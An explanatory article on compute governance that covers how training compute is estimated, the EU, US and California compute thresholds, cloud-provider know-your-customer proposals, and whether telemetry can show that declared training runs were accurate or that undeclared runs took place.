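# Compute governance proposals and the verification of AI training runs

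## Training compute and what a verifier needs to know

In AI policy, "compute" means both the computing work that goes into building and running AI models and the chips that do it. Compute governance uses those chips, and the records and physical traces they leave, to make and enforce rules about AI development. Governments already do some of this. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU rule relies on developers to report that amount themselves, and much of the research in this field is about how an outsider could check such figures.

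### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. The most familiar kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which was first made for drawing images. Researchers adopted GPUs for neural networks around 2010. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in 2022 AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

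A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeated computation over data. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training a leading model takes far more chips than a building full of ordinary servers could offer, so developers connect AI chips with fast networking into a cluster that works as one system. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By early 2025, frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research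 organisation RAND.

Running a single copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen, but popular models run in many copies at once. In older figures, the cloud company AWS put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Google put it at 60% of its machine-learning energy use for 2019 to 2021. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a verifier who knows only that a big cluster exists can tell little about what its owner does with it.

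### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle, often hundreds of thousands of times.

1. **Forward pass.** Each chip, or group of chips, takes its share of a batch of text and runs it through the model, which predicts every next token. The software compares the predictions with the real text and computes a single error score, the loss.
2. **Backward pass.** The chips work back through the model from the loss and calculate, for each parameter, how a small change would raise or lower the error. These values are the gradients.
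3. **Exchange of gradients.** Each chip has seen only its own share of the batch. The chips therefore send their gradients over the network and average them, so that every copy of the model receives the same correction.
4. **Parameter update.** The software nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch begins.

Very large models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the model across chips, which must pass intermediate results to each other during the forward and backward passes. Either way, thousands of chips compute, exchange data and compute again more or less in unison. This repeating cycle affects the facility's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected the cycle of training steps in simulated power readings for a whole facility.

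### How much work a run takes

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, 4 FLOP, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate results passed from one layer to the next.

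By this estimate, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hypothetical run would need about 5.6 million H100 chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a little over 23 days. This estimate uses two assumptions from a cost estimate by Sastry and colleagues: an H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations per second, and it achieves 30% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip does about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

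The formula is rough. In "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and later rounds of reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material. A rule that relies on FLOP has to specify which of these belong in the total.

A more basic problem for a verifier is that both inputs, parameters and tokens, come from the developer. A verifier who knows only the hardware can still calculate an upper limit on the compute used. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed for 30 days could do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 30% of peak they would do about 7.7 × 10^24. These figures fall on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. So a verifier can use a count of chips and days to rule out very large runs,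 but not to tell whether a run near the threshold crossed it.

### Why compute looks governable

The standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities. They start from the observation that compute matters. The compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers kept paying for it because performance on the training objective improves predictably with scale. The rest of the argument is about feasibility, and it compares compute with the other things that go into a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the trained model that comes out. Compute, they say, has four convenient properties:

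- **It is detectable.** Large clusters sit in industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, and may cost billions of dollars to build.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A published algorithm or dataset spreads by copying, and nobody can recall it.
- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and networking capacity.
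- **It comes from a concentrated supply chain.** A single firm, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board repeated the case in *Verification of Frontier AI*, with TSMC's share at about 90%.

An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding it would not show an inspector which models are on it. Some dangerous systems may also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

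Detectability has since faced the strongest challenge. In February 2024 the authors described massively decentralised training as technically infeasible, but warned that progress there would weaken their case. A year and a half later one of them, Janet Egan, co-wrote *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). She and her co-authors argue that new algorithms with less communication between chips are making it practical to spread a run over several clusters, or over hardware that volunteers contribute. Previously, the need to exchange gradients tied a run to one site. They expect both detection and shutdown to become harder, though they think export controls stay relevant.

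Compute also looks less quantifiable than it first did. A chip's capacity is easy to measure, but it is harder to verify what someone did with it. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computational power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

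Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, also treats the concentrated supply chain as a temporary advantage. The chip features that a treaty would most need might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and he thinks chip-making could disperse over a similar period. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, so a fixed FLOP limit allows a more capable model each year. The original reply to that point was that the most capable models will come from the few organisations with the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. This still has some force as an argument for overseeing frontier models, but it doesn't support a rule meant to keep a given capability out of reach permanently.

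### What a verifier may ask

Every proposal involves an operator, which runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and a verifier, which checks those claims. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or another state. Baker and colleagues call the two roles "Prover" and "Verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. The operator's statement of what work its chips did is called the declaration.

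The word "verification" covers several different questions:

- Where are the chips?
- Who uses them? Owners often rent them out, so the name on the building may not be the name behind the work.
- How much work did they do, in chip-hours or FLOP?
- What kind of work was it: training, inference, or something unrelated to AI such as a climate simulation?
- Did a declared training run happen as described, with the stated code, data and resulting model?
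- Did an undeclared training run take place?

Answering one of these questions may not help with the next. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists chip location, workload verification and workload classification as separate research problems. A verifier could know which building was used, who the customer was and how much they were billed for 5.6 million chip-hours, and could be confident that the work was training, but still not know whether the training data contained anything a rule forbids.

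According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must establish four things: that declared work was declared accurately, that it complies with the rules, that known clusters did no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A verifier needs all four to confirm that a company or country did not train a certain kind of model, but can skip some of them to confirm a positive claim, such as that a company trained a certain model in a certain way.

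The hardest question for a verifier is whether there was an undeclared run. A verifier can check a declared run by testing parts of its records, but an undeclared run comes with no records. The verifier instead has to account for all the chips and the hours they were available, and show that permitted work left too few hours for a forbidden run. This method, called compute accounting, requires the chip count, the available hours and the description of the work to be accurate. If a declaration passes off training as inference, the totals will balance and the verifier will wrongly conclude that there was no forbidden run.

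An accounting error that many industries would accept can be large enough to hide an entire training run. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and the verifier can account for 95% of their time. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously, which at the rate above could complete the hypothetical 6 × 10^24 FLOP run in about 47 days.

Hidden clusters are harder to verify, because the verifier has no operator's records or on-site sensors and must rely on chip sales records, satellite images or intelligence work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device to log all traffic in and out of a data centre, but leaves undeclared chips outside its scope. That is a reasonable way to divide up the engineering, but Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route with the lowest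 chance of discovery, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part.

### What operational telemetry could add

Operational telemetry is the routine measurement of running hardware's power, utilisation (how busy the chip is), memory use, temperature and network traffic. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and bandwidth for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. Ansari notes that the H100 has internal counters for operations, memory accesses and power, among other things.

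Telemetry is most directly useful for estimating how much work the chips did. In the example of 10,000 chips over 30 days, the ceiling was more than three times the likely total because nobody outside knew how busy the chips were. Utilisation data would narrow that gap but not close it, because a chip can register as busy while doing fairly little arithmetic.

It also helps identify the kind of work being done. Inference for the public needs steady internet traffic, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby and uses its bandwidth for exchanges between chips. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though under cooperative conditions.

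Verifiers can use telemetry to check whether a company's account of a declared run is consistent. A company that reports three weeks of training on 10,000 chips should have three weeks of matching power and network readings, including interruptions when hardware failed. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because two runs on different data can produce similar readings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise says that add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot verify the internal content of a computation.

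Telemetry can help detect undeclared runs only at metered sites. A verifier can ask for an explanation if a supposedly idle cluster draws full power for a month, but the verifier gets no readings from a cluster it does not know about. Telemetry also reveals little about who the customer is or where the chips are, beyond confirming that equipment at a known site is running.

False alarms limit all of these methods, because ordinary scientific computing can also use a lot of power for a long time. In April 2026 Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training from power data. Kimpson and colleagues have since detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs in simulation, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

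### Cooperative operators and the other kind

The value of this evidence depends on who produced it and what they stand to gain. A cooperative operator wants the verifier to reach the right answer, but its records may still contain accidental errors, such as missing logs or a job counted by two departments. Comparing the declaration with ordinary telemetry is a sensible way to find these errors.

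An operator with a reason to mislead the verifier also controls the machines, the software that reads their counters, and the labels on the resulting files. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest on-chip option against such an operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. A sensor that belongs to the verifier removes only some of the dependence on the operator. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) combined external current readings with the operator's declarations and found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the check.

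Most real operators will fall somewhere in between. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that companies hold back information for fear of competitors, and states for fear of exposing military or industrial weaknesses. Reluctance to share data is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Harack also argues that security features good enough for checking commercial models may not withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to defeat them.

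When chips are rented, the customer may mislead the verifier while the cloud company honestly reports what it can see. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to distinguish this case from one in which the cloud company is involved. The company should usually notice a violation on its own machines before an outside verifier does, so failing to report it could count as a sign of involvement.

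## Laws that set training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Thresholds appeal to legislators in large part because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training, when its abilities cannot yet be tested. The main thresholds so far are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. The laws also differ in what they require of developers that exceed the threshold, and not all of them require developers to report their training compute.

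### The American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two further duties. Companies had to report the existence and location of clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. American cloud companies had to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models on their machines and report them to the Secretary of Commerce.

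President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued. Ansari thinks the order showed that a government can administer compute reporting, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer had a reason to mislead.

California has since adopted the same threshold in state law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning and other material changes.

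Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) include a model escaping its developer's control or helping with biological weapons. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

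These duties do not include reporting training compute, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mentions no such requirement in its summary of the law. Each developer apparently calculates for itself whether it has passed 10^26, and state officials do not routinely see the calculation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Each state's definition of covered compute and reporting duties may differ from California's.

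### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act does ask for the number. It applies to "providers", meaning companies that put a model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two levels of compute:

- **Above 10^23 FLOP**, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, will normally count as a general-purpose model. The provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
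- **Above 10^25 FLOP**, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and that it therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips long before a large run begins, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute in advance and notify the Commission at that point if the estimate exceeds the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the FLOP figure to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute in case later training pushes the model above it.

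A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on planned safety measures. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Who checks the FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
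| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Rescinded January 2025 | Reports to the federal government | No independent technical check |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, risk and incident reports | No routine filing of the figure |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission's AI Office, largely from the provider's documents |

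### What counts as training compute in the EU

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run (the first, general stage of training), so any compute the provider adds later counts toward the same total. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular compute that directly updates its parameters. They count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

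The compute a provider uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward the training-compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to use less than that.

The compute used to generate **synthetic data**, or model-generated training material, counts if the data is not publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Generating the data can therefore take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a model of the same size on the best trillion. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, while training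 on the selected tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

**Reinforcement learning** has no specific rule in the guidelines' annex. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the software adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. The compute for updating the parameters clearly counts, and on a plain reading so does the compute for generating the attempts, since they are non-public data generated for training. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. The compute for running the reward model presumably counts under the general rule, but the annex doesn't address it.

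Providers can also leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one.

Erben and colleagues recommended some different counting rules. They would leave out general-purpose synthetic data because it does not itself update parameters and a developer can reuse it for other models, though they acknowledged that the Act's recitals suggest including it. For a model assembled from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they would count only the largest component, giving 10^25, whereas the Commission's rule on combined models seems to require the sum, 10^26. Even with perfect records, an auditor would need to know which definition applied before calling a reported figure wrong.

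The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 30% of peak speed performed 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider could report that figure in good faith when the true total was 30% higher, or about 10^25 FLOP, which is the threshold.

### What the Commission has been able to demand

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or delay these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments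 Enter Into Force*.

The AI Office, which handles these cases within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Neither set focused on compute figures, according to Mondaq.

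The Commission can request those figures. All providers of general-purpose models must document the training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption, and provide this information on request. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, but an evaluation mainly shows what the finished model can do and would give only indirect evidence of how many FLOP were used to train it.

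The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Two ways to estimate the figure

Providers can estimate compute from the hardware or from the model. Erben and colleagues set out both methods, and the Commission's guidelines adopt both. The hardware method uses this formula:

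FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run achieved. The model-based method is the earlier estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The simple formula gives a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation that allows for long texts. However, it requires the size of the model and its training data, which developers regard as trade secrets.

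Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simpler and reveals less. It also captures complicated training procedures automatically, as long as they run on chips the developer controls. But if a developer pays to use another company's model to generate training data, that compute does not appear in the developer's hardware records, even though the EU rule may require the developer to count it. The method also cannot separate training from other jobs running on the same chip.

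The main weakness in estimating training compute from chip-hours is that utilisation varies. Language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak, so two runs with the same chip-hours can differ threefold in FLOP. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model's published 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50% give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the result would be about 4 × 10^23. A regulator with measured utilisation would not need this assumption, and Erben and colleagues list utilisation logs for the whole run among the records a provider should keep. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every half hour, and they consider logs for every chip too unwieldy to submit. They would accept averages instead, which give a regulator much less detail to compare against power or network records.

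### Checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones

The JRC study treats these as separate problems. To check a declared amount, the AI Office can ask for both estimates and compare them. It can add a third by calculating chip-hours from the energy used in training. This is a modest use for operational telemetry, and the Act already requires providers to document energy consumption. But the provider also supplies the energy figure, so it adds less assurance than a reading from an independent meter.

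Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A provider could understate its compute by a factor of three, enough to bring a 2.5 × 10^25 run under the EU threshold, without producing a gap that large. Erben and colleagues say that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

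Records from cloud companies would give the AI Office a second source. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the legal authority to demand the data is unclear. The evidence is also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

To find undeclared runs, the AI Office would first have to identify who had enough chips for a large run, and then check whether any of them had put a model on the EU market without notifying it. The study suggests customer checks by cloud companies and a register of large clusters. The office could build the register from public announcements, disclosure rules and, as a last resort, satellite images or energy tracking.

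Whistleblowers can report false or missing compute figures. Regulators can also use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute it needed, and investigate if it performs unusually well for its reported size. A high score doesn't prove there was a hidden run, because the developer may have found a better method.

### Is FLOP a good proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She objects that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that much of the improvement comes from better data and training methods, which a FLOP count does not capture. She also objects that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific justification, and that any fixed number will go out of date. Erben and colleagues summarise and answer these objections.

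As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, because the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The JRC study's forecasts for the number of models over 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, a range so wide that the AI Office could hardly use it to plan its staffing.

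A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but keep raising it to monitor only the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues favour monitoring the most advanced models and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year. That fits the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold would keep up for only about a year and a half.

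The objection about inference compute is harder to answer. A developer can often get better results from a finished model, without adding to the training total, by letting it work longer on each question or by generating many answers and picking the best. Erben and colleagues reply that such techniques belong to the later use of a model and so fall outside a rule for developers, unless the developer builds them into training. That may be a sensible way to divide responsibility, but the objection to FLOP as a measure of risk still stands, because a model can become more capable after release without any change in its training total.

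The study is also a little inconsistent about how far the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. According to its summary, the correlation has weakened as training methods have changed. A later chapter warns that compute-based governance would fail entirely if developers could keep improving old models with little extra compute, but finds no sign of this. Lennart Heim, one of the study's authors, also helped write the original case for compute governance, so this is a defence by people already sympathetic to the idea.

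The best defense of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter, used to pick out a small group of models for a closer assessment of risk. The alternatives also have problems. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training and depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. A cost threshold would need constant adjustment as computing gets cheaper, and nobody agrees on which salaries and experiments to include.

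I find nothing in Hooker's objections that defeats this reply where the law really does use FLOP as a first filter.

In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption that the compute threshold creates, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't count as one, however capable it is.

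### What the laws take from the developer

Applying any of these thresholds requires knowing either how many chips a run used, for how long and at what utilisation, or the size of the model and its training data. Someone also has to decide which computing jobs count towards the model's total and which were failed experiments or safety tests. In the EU, the provider supplies all of this information and the compute estimate, and the AI Office can ask how the estimate was calculated. In California, the developer does the calculation and does not routinely have to file it.

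Telemetry could help check the hardware figures, but it would not show whether a given week of computing produced training data that the provider kept, data that it published, or an experiment that it abandoned. The EU rules treat these differently. To distinguish them, the AI Office would need job records that link each block of chip-hours to a purpose, and some reason to trust that the stated purposes are accurate.

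## Cloud companies as record keepers

Some of the job records a regulator would need already exist outside the developer's own files. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which must know how many chips each customer rented, and for how long, to bill them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed making these companies, which they call compute providers, intermediaries between AI developers and the state.

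Governments already use airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to report suspicious payments. Under the proposal, compute providers would similarly secure their data centres against model theft, record who used how much compute, verify that customers' activity matched what they had declared, and enforce the rules by refusing service. Providers can already close a customer's account, but they cannot block a particular model because they do not see which model a customer is running.

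### Knowing the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. American law requires banks to establish who their clients are, identify the people who ultimately own or control them, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute.

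The checks would start when a customer's total compute approached a threshold, perhaps the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would collect the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors and anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, and a general description of what the compute was for. It would check the names against government registers and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include an unclear source of funds or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

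Egan and Heim preferred having cloud companies keep records to banning Chinese customers. A cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip.

American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much lighter burden for cloud companies, since only a handful of customers would cross the threshold at first.

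A verifier can learn from know-your-customer (KYC) checks who is using the chips, but much less about what they are doing with them, because a provider cannot easily confirm the customer's stated purpose.

### What became of the American rules

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, not only those training very large models. Critics objected that the identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. In June 2026, well over a year after President Trump rescinded the order, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers' identities or share that information with the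 government.

Congress has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy from the United States. Such rentals are legal, even in data centres in the United States, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). In one deal, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 NVIDIA B200 chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have placed some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

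The House passed a revised version of the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to extend export controls to remote access where that access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If the department did issue rules, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the policy institute IAPS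 says the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Tan thinks the United States will eventually need some restriction of this kind, but sees reasons for delay. China could retaliate by limiting rare earth exports, and data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips. Rules that treated AI training differently from ordinary commercial use would also require providers to tell the two apart, and providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads.

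### What providers already record

They do, however, hold a good deal of relevant data from billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues set out what each kind could show and how easily a customer could distort it:

| Data | What it could help establish | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Identity | Yes | Much of it |
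| Number and type of chips, network layout | Type of work, amount of compute | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Chip-hours | Type of work, amount of compute | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Type of work, amount of compute | Yes, at least some providers | Yes, with a loss of efficiency |
| Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Type of work, amount of compute | Some providers | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
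| Code, training data and settings | Details of the run | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest to distort, but they mainly show how large a job could have been. A provider would rely more on power, traffic and utilisation to tell training from inference, and these depend on how the customer runs its software.

### Working out the type and amount of work

In the approach Heim and colleagues describe, a cloud provider first uses hardware to narrow the search for large training runs. Few customers ask for tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them, so the provider can ignore almost everyone else. It would then check the remaining customers for the typical features of a large training run, which Heim and colleagues expected in 2024 to be fairly constant utilisation and regular traffic that stayed mostly between the chips.

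A provider could set fixed limits for these features, or record example jobs on its own clusters and train a classifier on them. Each large customer would be asked to declare what a job was, and the provider would compare the declaration with the measurements and investigate any mismatch or uncertain classification. None of this requires access to the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the typical features will change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning is an awkward case because part of the run is inference.

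A provider can estimate the amount of compute with the hardware formula from the EU guidelines. Without asking the customer, it knows every input except utilisation. Heim and colleagues call the estimate "theoretical" if the provider assumes the utilisation and "empirical" if it uses measurements from the hardware.

The number of chips needed for a training run depends heavily on the assumptions. The paper estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used earlier, 990 trillion operations per second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough.

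Even if a provider measures a customer's total compute, that total is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have divided the chips among several runs. A limit based on the provider's records would still improve on a figure that comes only from the developer.

Heim and colleagues did not test any of this on real workloads. Based on public documentation, providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers, they judged compute accounting feasible and the classification of large training and inference jobs "likely feasible". But they warn that even the 5% error rate that classifiers have reached in research settings may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Reuel and colleagues list it as an open question whether provider data can support reliable classification.

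### Runs spread over several providers

When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting larger sums to stay below the limit. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among cloud providers so that none of them saw a reportable amount of compute.

If all the parts of a training run use one cloud provider, that provider can add up their compute from its own records. If the parts are spread across several providers, somebody has to combine the records, and Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict information sharing between competitors.

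Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would make it impractical to split a training run across cloud providers to stay below it. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. But a run only slightly above the threshold would need far fewer providers.

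Seferis and Fist (2026) give a more detailed answer in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Fist also co-wrote the original cloud proposal. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that each knows its customers and records the kinds of data listed above, and that all share reports on large jobs. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months.

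Each provider would first classify its own jobs by total compute, speed and the bandwidth between servers. A job above the limits for all three counts as training, and a job above any one limit counts as "potentially training". The next step is to add up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

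Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computing that training requires. They report no experiments testing this. The method also adds up jobs for each customer, so it can be no more reliable than the identity checks it uses.

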